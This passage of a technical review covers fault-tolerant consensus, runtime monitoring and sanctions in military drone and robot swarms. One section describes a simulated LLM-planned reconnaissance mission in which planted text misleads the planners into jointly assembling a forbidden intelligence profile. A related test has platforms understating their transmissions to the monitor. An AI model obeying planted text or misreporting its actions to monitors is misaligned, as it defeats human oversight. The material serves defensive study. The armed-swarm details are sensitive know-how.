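Each of these links includes robot 1 or robot 6, so a matching can contain at most two of them. The algorithm picks 0–1 and 3–6, so the group blocks robots 0, 1, 3 and 6 and continues to trust 2, 4 and 5. The group now ignores observations from both liars, but also from two honest robots, 0 and 3, which still follow the target and relay messages.

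In this example, the group now ignores robot 3, even though it was the one that had found the target. The links 0–1 and 5–6 would have formed an equally large matching without excluding robot 3, but the accusations give no reason to prefer either matching. The robots all use the same algorithm so that they at least make the same choice.

In return, the protocol limits the damage from false accusations. Three captured drones in a group of ten could accuse all seven others, making 21 false accusations, and a rule that blocked every accused drone would then block every uncompromised one. A matching pairs each captured drone with at most one other drone, so it would block at most three uncompromised drones along with their three accusers, leaving four drones to take part in the verdict.

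False accusations could also use up the drones' radio message allowance. If each of the seven uncompromised drones rebroadcast all 21 accusations once, the total would be 168 messages, nearly three minutes' allowance. Combining several accusations in one message would reduce the number of messages.

To be sure of blocking every liar, the group needs accusations that link any set of liars to at least as many different uncompromised robots. If only robot 3 had accused 1 and 6, the matching could have used robot 3 only once, and one of the liars would have remained unblocked. The protocol cannot block a captured drone before its attack if the drone obeys every rule until then, because the others have no grounds to accuse it.

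### Three simulated tasks

Wardega and colleagues simulated the protocol in three tasks and compared it with W-MSR in two of them:

| Task | Honest and lying robots | False messages | Result with the blocklist | Result with W-MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a moving target | 200 and 100 | Target positions about 0.4 metres from each liar | Almost no error once the robots had blocked all the liars | With F = 100, the target's position did not spread. With F = 15, some robots tracked it, but the liars kept their influence. |
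| Synchronise clocks | 100 and 45 | The true time plus 1,000 steps | Errors of up to 1,000 steps until about step 400, then small | With F = 45, the clocks did not converge. With F = 10, they settled between the true and false times. |
| Work out their own positions | 120 and 50 | The liar's own position shifted by up to 20 metres along each axis | Errors near 20 metres at first, then small | No comparison, because the task does not use averaging |

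Wardega and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the robots in the tracking task had blocked all 100 liars by about step 200, and in another part that this took until about step 400. The accusation rules for the other tasks were simpler. In the clock task, half of the honest robots had precise clocks and accused the source of any time later than their own. In the position task, 80 of the honest robots knew exactly where they were, and the rules were based on detecting position reports that had arrived impossibly fast. When the blocklist was switched off in that task, the liars caused large errors throughout.

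W-MSR failed in the tracking task because each robot needs at least 201 neighbours to tolerate 100 liars, and the robots' radios reached only four metres. At least 101 honest robots also had to see the target at once for the group's estimate to follow it. With the blocklist, it was enough for one robot that the others had not blocked to see the target.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the accusation rules use facts about the target's speed and visibility that W-MSR does not. The attack was also fairly easy to catch. The liars sent false observations continuously, and the described strategies include no coordinated false accusations, although the protocol allows for them. A captured drone that sent one false report at a critical moment might do damage before the others blocked it. Wardega and colleagues accept that their method lets liars have temporary influence while accusations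 accumulate, whereas W-MSR limits them from the start if F is high enough and the network is robust enough.

### When an honest machine is wrong

The blocklist needs no quorum, so a partition does not stop it. If the drones split into groups of six and four, each group could calculate its own list and, with enough accusations, block all the liars. The two lists might contain different honest drones, and the groups would have to reconcile them when contact resumed.

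The protocol needs no quorum because it assumes that an honest robot never makes a false accusation. Wardega and colleagues leave systems without this guarantee for future work, and armed drones probably could not provide it. An honest robot whose view of the target was blocked by a wall could wrongly accuse a truthful observer. A drone with a GPS error could wrongly accuse a neighbour of entering the forbidden zone.

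Even a low error rate would produce many false accusations. Suppose each of the seven uncompromised drones checks the other six once a minute and wrongly accuses 2% of the time, the rate used for false flags earlier. The seven make 42 checks a minute, so they produce a false accusation about every 71 seconds. Each one links two uncompromised drones, so it is no longer true that every link includes a liar. The protocol has no step for withdrawing an accusation, so the links accumulate. All ten drones would be blocked if the three captured drones were each paired with a different uncompromised one and false accusations divided the remaining four into two pairs.

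Designers could reduce the problem by allowing accusations only for violations much larger than the measurement error, such as a drone 200 metres inside the zone when positions are accurate to 20 metres. This rule would miss small violations and would not help if a false GPS signal shifted the accuser's calculated position by 300 metres. Expulsion votes have a similar weakness. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), swarms that voted out suspected liars also removed some honest robots.

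### Drones that copy their neighbours

All of these methods assume that uncompromised drones report what they observed. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026) analyses drones that may not, because they earn a higher reward for agreeing with their neighbours. Each drone observes whether a target is present and reports either what it saw or the opposite. In each round, a randomly chosen drone copies a neighbour's strategy, favouring neighbours that have earned more. A captured drone reverses its report with a fixed probability and never copies another drone's strategy.

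The model predicts the share of uncompromised drones that end up reporting the opposite of what they saw. Let e be the probability that a drone's own observation is wrong, b the number of captured drones per uncompromised one, and a the probability that a captured drone reverses its report. If the reward has only a weak effect on copying, the share p settles at:

p = [2e(1 − e)(1 + b) + (1 − 2e)²ba] / [(1 + b) − (1 − 2e)²]

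With an observation error of 10% and one captured drone for every two uncompromised ones, p is about 61% if the captured drones reverse 80% of their reports, exactly 50% if they reverse half, and about 43% if they reverse 30%. As long as there are some captured drones and observations are better than guesses, p exceeds 50% only when the captured drones reverse more than half of their reports, whatever the values of e and b.

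The threshold barely depends on the number of liars because copying alone ruins the reports. Drones in the model judge their neighbours' strategies from imperfect observations, so mistakes spread from one to the next. Even with no captured drones, p drifts to 50% and the reports carry almost no information, so a small influence from captured drones can decide the verdict. In the model, captured drones that lie only 30% of the time improve the reports, reducing p from 50% to 43%. Real attackers are unlikely to lie so rarely. According to the analysis, the drift comes from this particular copying rule, not from cooperative sensing in general.

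Past the threshold, majority voting does worse than chance. In simulations of 500 drones whose captured members reversed 80% of their reports, voting gave the right answer less than 0.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two methods that weight drones by reputation also stayed below 0.4%. They raise a drone's reputation when its report matches the group's decision, so once the majority is wrong, misled drones gain reputation and accurate ones lose it. In one series of runs, the accuracy of both voting and the reputation methods collapsed within about two rounds. When the captured drones reversed only 30% of their reports, all the methods were right more than 99% of the time.

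The proposed remedy was right at least 99.95% of the time under the stronger attack. A ground station uses the model to predict how many uncompromised drones the attackers have misled at each moment. It then calculates whether the reports it has received are more probable with a target present or absent. If most reports are predicted to be reversed, the station can in effect undo the reversal.

To do this, the station needs estimates of how many drones the enemy has captured and how often those drones lie. Accuracy stayed above 99% when both estimates were 20% too high or too low. But if the true attack rate is 80%, errors of that size leave the estimate between 64% and 96%, so the station still correctly assumes that captured drones lie more than half the time. If it assumed 80% and the true rate was 30%, it could reverse reports that were mostly right.

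The remedy also depends on a ground station, which a jammed swarm cannot reach. One of the drones could do the calculation instead, but that drone might be captured. A swarm out of contact would be safer if each drone kept to the observations it had first signed and did not copy the others.

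## Finding violations that no single machine commits

Quorums and blocklists deal with a particular drone that may have broken a rule, but sometimes there is no such suspect. In a collective violation, several platforms together commit a breach although each one obeys its own limits. For example, the ten drones break their shared limit of 60 messages a minute if each sends seven.

Collective violations also occur outside military networks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes groups of AI agents whose answers are each harmless but reveal private information when combined. In one defence it proposes, the agents discuss a risky query and vote on whether to block it.

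### Four permitted pieces, one forbidden package

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission by three drones and one ground vehicle. Each platform used a large language model to plan its tasks and conventional software to steer. Their orders were to watch two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone, and not assemble or transmit a complete intelligence profile of a certain facility without approval.

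Planted text misled the planners. One platform then collected the facility's coordinates, another took images, a third recorded details of its communications, and the fourth mapped its access routes. Each platform had permission to collect its own piece, but the four pieces together made up the forbidden profile.

Three tiers of runtime monitors checked the mission:

- A monitor on each platform checked that platform's own limits, such as how much it could transmit and which sensors it could use.
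- A squad coordinator combined the reports of nearby platforms and checked rules for that subgroup, such as how many of them could be in a zone at once.
- A mission monitor received the reports from all squads and checked the rules for the whole group.

The mission monitor looked for three violations, each within a sliding period of W seconds that ended at the present:

1. The platforms had collected all four pieces, and nobody had authorised this.
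2. Their transmissions added up to more than the group's limit, which made the group harder for an enemy to locate.
3. A platform had entered a sensitive zone without prior authorisation.

In the notation used for the ten drones' orders, with ∧ for "and", the first violation is:

ONCE[0,W] coordinates ∧ ONCE[0,W] images ∧ ONCE[0,W] communications ∧ ONCE[0,W] access ∧ ¬ONCE[0,W] authorised

No platform's own records can establish this when each platform has collected only one piece. The zone entry is less clearly a collective violation, because a single drone committed it. A monitor on that drone could have detected the violation if it had held a copy of the authorisations.

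### When "no violation" becomes "unknown"

The mission monitor's verdict has two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". The second grades the evidence as sound if it is all there, degraded if records arrived in the wrong order, incomplete if a record is missing, and unavailable if a platform has stopped reporting. The group's evidence gets the worst grade given to any contributing platform's evidence.

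If the monitor finds no violation but the evidence is not sound, it reports "unknown". It can still report "violation" when records are missing. Suppose nine of the ten drones each report seven messages and the tenth is silent. The nine have sent 63, which breaks the group's limit whatever the tenth did. If only eight report, the known total of 56 is within the limit, but the two silent drones might have sent none or 20. Reporting "no violation" could then be a false all-clear, which means reporting compliance when the group has broken a rule.

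*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, proves that a monitor must sometimes answer "unknown". The proof covers rules that need evidence from at least two platforms, where an enemy can block messages and the monitor must answer by a deadline. Suppose the monitor has records of three pieces and nothing from the fourth platform. That platform may have completed the violation by mapping the access routes while jamming blocked its report, or it may have collected nothing. The monitor has the same data in both cases, so either "violation" or "no violation" could be wrong.

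The monitor must therefore be able to detect missing evidence. In the July design, the squad coordinator numbers each platform's records, so if record 5 follows record 3, the mission monitor can detect that record 4 is missing. A clock next to the mission monitor ticks once a second whether or not messages arrive, so the monitor can also detect when a platform has stopped reporting.

A gap in the numbering of the records appears only when a later record arrives, so the loss of a platform's last record would go unnoticed. In the follow-up, each platform also regularly sent a short summary containing the number of its latest record. The summary took up 24 of the 364 bytes that a platform sent in each reporting period. The monitor gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks without the summaries and at none of 69 with them.

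Missing evidence can cause false alarms too. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues treat all three violations as findings that later evidence cannot overturn. This is true of the transmission limit, since extra records can only raise the total. But the other two are violations only if nobody gave an authorisation. If jamming blocked the record of a real authorisation, the monitor could report a violation that never happened. When they replayed a permitted mission with a lost image record and a jammed drone, they got no false alarms, but that replay did not include a lost authorisation.

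### The fault tests

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues ran the attack three times: without faults, with the image record missing, and with one drone jammed so that it could not transmit. Each run contained all three violations, for a total of nine. The researchers compared the evidence-aware monitor with single-platform monitors and with an ordinary central monitor that collected reports from all the platforms but could not tell when some were missing.

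| Monitor | No fault | Image record lost | One drone jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-platform monitors | Found 0 of 3 | Found 0 of 3 | Found 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | Found 3 of 3 | Found 2 of 3 | Found 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Evidence-aware monitor | Found 3 of 3 | Found 2 of 3, 1 unknown | Found 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The test's setup explains the single-platform monitors' score of nine. These monitors cannot express a rule about the group, and the test counted each violation as a false all-clear if all of them reported compliance.

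The evidence-aware monitor and the ordinary one both found six of the nine violations. They differed on the three that the faults had hidden. Without the image record, the package seemed to lack a piece. Without the jammed drone's reports, the package seemed to lack a different piece, and the group's transmissions seemed to be within the limit. The ordinary monitor reported "no violation" in all three cases, while the evidence-aware one reported "unknown". The evidence-aware monitor therefore gave no false all-clears, but a monitor that always reported "unknown" would also give none, so this result matters only together with the six detections.

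Removing one safeguard at a time showed what each contributed. Without the check for gaps, the monitor gave one false all-clear when the image record was missing. Without the clock, it gave two when the drone was jammed. In 500 further missions with random timing and a random missing record, the evidence-aware monitor never gave a false all-clear, while the ordinary monitor gave one every time. These all-or-nothing results follow from how the monitors are designed, and Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of accuracy in the field.

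The monitor also raised no false alarms in seven permitted missions that resembled the attacks, such as collecting the full profile with approval or stopping after three of the four pieces. When it found a violation, it listed the platforms and records involved. The list was correct in all six cases with a known set of contributors.

### Timeouts, delays and scale

The clock needs a timeout, a length of silence after which the monitor marks a platform's evidence as unavailable. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues tested three settings in 300 simulated missions with irregular communications. A timeout of two seconds produced about 2.9 false silence flags per mission. Five seconds reduced the false flags to about 0.5 per mission and detected jamming in about four seconds. Ten seconds eliminated the false flags but took about nine seconds to detect jamming. The researchers considered five seconds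 the best compromise.

With that setting, each of the ten drones would have to transmit at least once every five seconds to avoid a flag. The group would then send at least 120 messages a minute, twice its limit of 60. If each drone reported every 30 seconds instead, the group would send only 20 messages a minute, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 600 metres between reports. Drones that never transmit, like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia, would always have the status "unavailable".

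Computing time is a much smaller problem. The mission monitor checked a simulated swarm of 1,000 platforms in 1.2 milliseconds. A report took a median of 3.7 milliseconds to travel through the messaging software and produce a verdict, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped 10% of messages and the software had to resend them. These tests ran on one computer, so they leave out the delays of real radios between moving aircraft. In the outdoor flights described below, a single broadcast between drones usually took 300 to 500 milliseconds, roughly 100 times the 3.7-millisecond median.

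If the platforms collect the four pieces at equal intervals, the collection lasts three intervals, and the monitor detects it only if its sliding period is at least that long. An enemy could spread the collection over several missions to escape a monitor that starts afresh on each one. A longer period requires the monitor to store more records.

### A radio sensor that exposes false reports

In their main tests, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues assumed that planted text could mislead a planner but not alter what the platform reported about its actions. They relaxed this assumption in one additional test, in which the four platforms reported sending 800 bytes in total, below the group's limit of 900, but had actually sent 1,200. A monitor that relied on their reports found no violation. An independent radio sensor measured the full 1,200 bytes, which allowed the monitor to report the violation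 and identify the platforms that had understated their transmissions. When the simulated enemy jammed the sensor, the monitor returned "unknown".

The measurements do not have to be exact. In 400 other simulated missions, each platform's figure had a random error with a typical size of 60 bytes. The sum of the four figures still ranked a mission that broke the limit above one that did not about 96% of the time, while a single platform's figure did no better than chance.

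In the ten-drone group, the drones could act as the sensors by counting the transmissions they receive from their neighbours. A captured drone could hide some transmissions from some neighbours, so several drones would have to compare counts. The method is much less promising for the intelligence package, because a camera emits nothing for other drones to detect when it takes a picture. A captured drone could photograph the facility and leave this out of its report. There would be no gap in the numbering, because the coordinator numbers only the records it receives.

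### What the centre has to survive

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues assume that no enemy can take over the mission monitor, which runs with its clock on a central node. If jamming cut the swarm off from that node, the clock would correctly mark every platform as silent, and the collective verdicts would become "unknown" unless the records already received proved a violation. The node also could not send these verdicts to the drones. The design therefore suits a swarm that loses some messages or members better than one that loses its link to the node entirely.

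The squad coordinators are also vulnerable, because each is a physical machine that an enemy could destroy. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested this with the earlier design's numbering. When a coordinator was destroyed, the records it had not yet forwarded disappeared along with their numbers. Its successor started a new sequence, so the mission monitor found no gap. False all-clears occurred in all six runs and could continue for the rest of the mission, a window of 22 monitoring steps.

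If each platform numbered its own records, the gap became visible when the platform next reported, which cut the window to seven steps. To remove the window completely, the monitor had to issue verdicts only for the period in which every platform had confirmed its records, and those verdicts were 4.3 steps old on average. The platforms also had to keep each record until the mission monitor itself acknowledged it, so that they could resend missing records through the new coordinator. All six runs then eventually produced a verdict, whereas none did when platforms deleted records as soon as the coordinator acknowledged them.

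The same rule about confirmed periods fixes a flaw in the July design. Until the timeout expires, a platform that jamming has just silenced still looks complete, so a monitor that judges the present moment can give a false all-clear. The zero in the fault tests applies only to the faults and times that Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues examined.

A drone that stops reporting creates another ambiguity. Suppose each drone has to watch one sector. If the silent drone has left the mission, nobody is watching its sector, but if it is only jammed, it may still be doing its job. In the follow-up's tests, a monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears. Requiring departing drones to send a numbered notice eliminated these errors. A drone that an enemy shoots down cannot send a notice, so the verdict on its sector would stay "unknown" unless another drone reported the loss.

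### Monitoring without a central node

Drones don't need a central monitor to check a rule when two of them hold all the evidence required. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested this outdoors with eight quadcopters and a rule against collisions. Each quadcopter calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to its neighbours. A neighbour braked if its box overlapped with the one it received. When a ground station deliberately sent all eight to the same point, they stopped before colliding.

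A check took about half a second, mostly for the radio broadcast, but the slowest broadcasts in later flights took two to three seconds. If a box arrived after its four seconds had passed, the receiver could conclude only that its safety was uncertain. The onboard computers could in theory have handled 3,968 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expected radio congestion to cause trouble with far fewer. Two broadcasts per second from each drone would also far exceed the ten drones' message limit. Such outdoor evidence is rare, as only 1% of the 330 recent swarm papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed included outdoor tests with more than three drones.

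Rules about the whole group are harder to check, because each drone may have received different records. In *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) studied monitors that work at different speeds and may crash. They proved that some rules cannot be checked if each monitor can only answer "true" or "false", however the group interprets the answers.

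Their example is the choice of a leader. The group is in order if all participating machines name the same machine and that machine is itself participating. Each monitor shares its choice, reads the choices available so far, and gives one of three opinions:

- Green means that all the choices agree and the leader is among the participants.
- Orange means that all the choices agree but the leader has not yet appeared.
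- Red means that the choices conflict.

The group is in order if at least one opinion is green and none is red. Suppose machine 1 names machine 2, which has not yet appeared. The correct verdict is "not in order" at first, becomes "in order" when machine 2 appears and names itself, and changes back when machine 3 names itself. Two possible opinions are not enough to handle these reversals, because a slow monitor and a fast one may base their opinions on different stages. For n monitors, some rules need n + 1 possible opinions, and that number is always enough.

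In *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extend this to rules in temporal logic. A rule's alternation number, k, is the maximum number of times its verdict can flip as more facts arrive. Their method needs at most 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 different verdicts, where ⌈k/2⌉ is half of k, rounded up. The additional verdicts express degrees of confidence that the group has kept or broken the rule.

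A ban on collecting all four pieces has an alternation number of 1, because the verdict can change only from compliance to violation. An exception for authorised collection raises the number to 2, since news of an authorisation can change the verdict back. The ten drones' rule on attacks behaves similarly. With two targets, a monitor might learn of the first attack, then its authorisation, then the second attack, then its authorisation. The verdict would change four times, and the method would use up to eight different verdicts. Decentralised monitors need these gradations because they may hold different evidence. The mission monitor's "unknown" serves a separate purpose, which is to handle evidence suppressed by an enemy, and even a single monitor needs it.

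This theory needs no central monitor, but it still requires some contact. Someone has to collect the monitors' opinions and interpret them together. The model also assumes a memory that all the monitors can read. Exchanging messages is equivalent only if fewer than half of the monitors can crash. Jamming that splits ten drones into two groups of five would cut each drone off from half the group. Bonakdarpour and colleagues also assume that monitors may stop working but never report false information.

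If some monitors may lie, more of them have to witness each event. Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, consider rules for which compliance is certain only when a monitor has every event. If up to t monitors may crash, at least t + 1 must witness each event. If up to t may lie, at least 2t + 1 must witness it, and anyone who relies on the verdict also needs t + 1 matching reports. With three captured drones among ten, seven drones would have to witness every event, and four would have to report the same verdict. Seven drones might well receive the same radio message, but in the reconnaissance mission only the platform that collected each piece witnessed it. These results assume that every message between uncompromised monitors eventually arrives.

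Without a central clock, the drones' records may also disagree about the order of events. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, handle this by assuming a known limit on each clock's error. If the limit is one second, two records up to two seconds apart may describe the same moment, so a monitor could not tell whether an authorisation stamped at second 100 came before or after a zone entry stamped at second 101. Their program finds all the possible moments at which a rule could hold, and they tested it with up to 50 machines. It analyses recordings after the event and assumes that no machine fails. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) describes monitors that work while the system runs, also with a known limit on clock error, but leaves monitors that crash or send false reports for future work.

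A commander can avoid some of these problems by replacing a group limit with individual ones before launch. If each of the ten drones may send at most six messages a minute, the group cannot exceed 60 messages a minute unless at least one drone breaks its own limit, and any neighbour in range can count that drone's messages. However, a drone with urgent news could not use the allowance of a silent one. If no drone may photograph the facility, the group cannot complete the forbidden package without an individual violation, but it also loses the images it had permission to take.

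## Acting on a verdict: blocking, disarming and expelling machines

A verdict against a drone has no effect until other machines act on it. They could respond in at least five ways, from mildest to most severe:

| Sanction | Does the suspect have to cooperate? | Cost if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore its reports | No | The group loses one drone's observations |
| Withdraw its permission to fire | Yes, unless separate hardware controls the weapon | The group loses one weapon |
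| Send it home | Yes | The group loses the drone for this mission |
| Physically obstruct it | No | A collision could destroy two good drones |
| Expel it | Not to cancel its vote, but its weapon may stay live | The group loses the drone and may mistake it for an enemy |

A faulty drone that still runs its proper software will obey an order to hold fire or fly home, but a captured one may ignore them. Expulsion cancels the captured drone's vote and its access to the group's messages, but the drone is still in the air with its warhead. The remaining drones also need a way to tell an expelled member from an enemy. Otherwise they could repeat the error of the Patriot incidents, in which Patriot batteries targeted friendly aircraft that had failed an identity check.

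Robots can physically block each other. In *Swarm Oracle*'s experiments, groups of three or four robots programmed as attackers formed a wall in front of a landmark that the others had to reach. These were small, slow ground robots. A drone that blocked another at 20 metres per second could destroy both, and the wreckage might fall on the hospital that the blocking drone was trying to protect.

A group can sanction a machine without knowing why it misbehaved. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that plans a medical evacuation. The agent obtains a protective marking for the aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo and requests the crossing. Whether this is perfidy, the abuse of protected status to betray an enemy's trust, depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish.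 The monitor refuses the crossing anyway because a marked medical aircraft must not carry ammunition. Similarly, drones can try to stop a neighbour heading for the forbidden zone without working out whether it is captured or broken.

Collective violations are harder to sanction. In the reconnaissance mission that Kekatos and colleagues describe, the mission monitor would identify all four platforms that collected pieces of the forbidden package, if nobody had forged their identities. Grounding all four would end the mission, but blocking the collection of the last piece would have prevented the violation.

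### The Simplex design

Engineers can already restrain a single machine from the inside. In the Simplex design, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the vehicle. If a monitor detects that the vehicle is approaching an unsafe state, a simpler, verified controller takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777, which has a highly optimised main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

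*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this switching from shielding, which leaves the main controller in charge but rejects or changes individual actions. Shielding would suit a drone that is about to fire without authorisation, because only the firing has to be blocked. A drone whose navigation has failed would need to switch controllers. In both cases the main controller can propose any action but can carry it out only if the monitor's conditions are met.

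The US Air Force has used an automatic takeover system on F-16s since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor watching from another aircraft radioed the unconscious student three times, ordering him to recover. The onboard system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had judged the danger correctly but could not move the student's controls, and a drone's peers would likewise be unable to move its controls.

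A takeover also has to begin early enough. Hobbs and colleagues separate states that satisfy a rule now from states in which the vehicle can still avoid breaking it later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but it will. For a drone flying straight at the forbidden zone at speed v, with maximum braking a and a delay t before braking starts, the distance d to the boundary must satisfy:

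d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

The drone, flying at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. A half-second onboard check raises this to 50 metres. If the drone's peers took ten seconds to vote, they would have to begin while it was at least 240 metres from the boundary.

The backup controller needs a safe state to move into. A quadcopter can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest having it loiter in a safe circle. Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so designers can use backup controllers that work well but are too complex to verify in advance. The paper applies the method to simulated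 groups of robots and F-16s.

### When the objection comes from a peer

Simplex assumes that the monitor is trustworthy. A peer has less information about the suspect's internal state than an onboard monitor does, and its objection takes longer to arrive and may be deliberately false. If one objection were enough to force a takeover, a single captured drone in a group of ten could ground the other nine by sending each of them one message. A safer rule would have one objection trigger an immediate onboard recheck and several trigger a takeover.

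An onboard recheck is useless if malware controls the computer that performs it. *S3A* (2012) addresses this problem with the Simplex architecture, putting the safety controller and the switching logic on a chip separate from the main processor. To enforce sanctions by peers, that chip would have to check the signatures on their objections itself and physically control the firing circuit. An enemy who took over the main computer would then still be unable to fire without permission. This protection would fail if the enemy had replaced the chip before launch.

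*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every machine its own Simplex controller, which also accounts for its neighbours' positions and speeds. Each pair of neighbours shares the duty of avoiding a collision equally. A machine switches to its safe controller if the pair could reach an unrecoverable state within one time step. To avoid repeated switching, it switches back only when the margin is large enough for several steps. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the group stays safe if every machine follows the design, so the proof does not cover deliberate ramming by a captured drone.

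### Five votes on permission to fire

Suppose a drone's firing circuit stays locked until enough of five peers have signed an approval. The drone also needs a valid human authorisation, and the peers check only whether the attack fits the commander's constraints. The enemy has captured two of the five peers, which now approve forbidden attacks and refuse permitted ones.

| Approvals required | Mistaken honest peers needed to pass a forbidden attack | Can the captured pair block a permitted attack? |
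|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Not unless two honest peers also fail to approve |
| 3 | One | Only if an honest peer also fails to approve |
| 4 | Two | Yes |
| 5, so that any peer may veto | Three | Yes, and either one could do it alone |

If two of a swarm's five peers are captured and any peer may veto, the captured pair can disarm the swarm by refusing every attack. If three approvals are enough, the pair needs only one honest peer to approve a forbidden attack by mistake. If each honest peer makes that mistake 2% of the time, independently of the others, the pair can pass about 5.9% of forbidden attacks. Requiring four approvals reduces this to about 0.12%, but then the pair can block every attack. The 0.12% figure is too low if the honest peers run the same recognition software, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

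With five peers, three is the only threshold at which the captured pair can neither pass nor block an attack alone. It leaves no margin, because a permitted attack then needs approval from all three honest peers, and jamming one of their links would stop it. More peers would provide a margin. Let n be the number of peers, f the number captured, m the number of honest mistakes that it should take to pass a forbidden attack, and r the number of honest approvals that the group can afford to lose. The threshold must be at least f + m and at most n − f − r, so:

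n ≥ 2f + m + r

With two captured peers, requiring two honest mistakes and allowing for one lost approval takes seven peers and a threshold of four.

This vote is simpler than the quorum decisions above because the drones need not all reach the same verdict. If too few approvals arrive, the weapon stays locked. A commander may accept many wrong refusals to prevent one wrong approval, though less readily if the drones are defending people from an incoming attack. Another option is to let a single veto delay an attack without cancelling it. If each peer could impose one ten-second delay per target, the captured pair could delay a permitted attack by at most 20 seconds.

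### A shared ledger and a token economy

To enforce sanctions without a central station, the drones need a common record of who is a member and how each has voted. A blockchain is one way to keep it. Each machine stores a copy of a ledger made up of blocks, each containing a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later block. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger, which every machine runs on the same entries and with the same result.

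Bitcoin's method of adding blocks requires large amounts of computation and energy. The robot swarms described below use a less demanding method called proof of authority, in which designated robots take turns adding blocks. This method fails if the enemy controls a majority of those robots, and *Swarm Oracle* puts the limit at about a third when their clocks are not synchronised.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, used such a ledger to make lying expensive. Up to 24 small robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share that was white, which was really 25%. Lying robots always reported 0%. The smart contract worked as follows:

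1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. When the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it rejects any that differ from the current group estimate by more than 20 percentage points. It skips this test in the opening round, when there is no group estimate yet.
3. It averages the remaining estimates to produce a new group estimate.
4. It refunds the robots whose estimates it accepted and divides the other robots' payments among them.

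For example, if the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens in total, and each of the other 13 gets its 40 back plus about 9.2. All robots also receive a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a block every 15 seconds, a robot whose estimates the contract always rejected could afford to submit only four in the first hour.

With nine of the 24 robots reporting false values, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points in both the physical and the simulated runs. An average that weighted every robot equally would have been wrong by about nine points. But the sanction also affected honest robots. In one long simulation, two earned far fewer tokens than the rest because they had submitted poor estimates before they had seen enough of the floor. The test also accepted moderately false reports. A robot that always reported 10%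 would have been only 15 points off the true value, so once the group estimate was correct, the contract would have kept giving it tokens.

Strobel and colleagues argue that a swarm of mutually untrusting robots needs every component of a blockchain. *Swarm Oracle* says a blockchain is not strictly necessary but is a convenient way to put reports in order and stop a robot from spending the same token twice. For ten drones with certificates from one commander, a signed list of members might be enough. A ledger would also add radio traffic. If every drone transmitted each new block once, four blocks a minute would use 40 of the group's 60 messages per minute.

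### Weighting votes by reputation

*Swarm Oracle* uses tokens as voting power. Its 12 physical robots looked for coloured landmarks and voted on which one carried a tag marking it as valuable. Each robot had to deposit a fixed share of its tokens with every report, and the group decided once the total deposits on a proposal exceeded two thirds of the maximum that all the robots combined could deposit. The side with more tokens won and took the other side's deposits. The contract could also issue new tokens to the winners, which reduced the relative voting power of robots that had abstained.

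The two-thirds threshold, like the quorum of seven for ten drones, is high enough to make a false result difficult and low enough that a small minority cannot block decisions. If 12 robots have equal holdings, a decision becomes possible once there are eight deposits. Four attackers can account for half of those, so one mistake by an honest robot can give them a majority.

In 160 trials on the physical robots with one to four attackers, the group rejected every false proposal the attackers started. In 400 longer simulated trials, each with four attackers, the average time to reach an agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 as the attackers lost tokens. In five of the simulated trials, however, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Those five trials illustrate how an early false verdict makes the next one more likely in any system that gives more power to the winners of past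 votes.

### A swarm that votes on its own membership

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* describes a swarm whose robots can expel each other. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run as smart contracts. The robots again estimated the share of white tiles, but new robots could join during the run.

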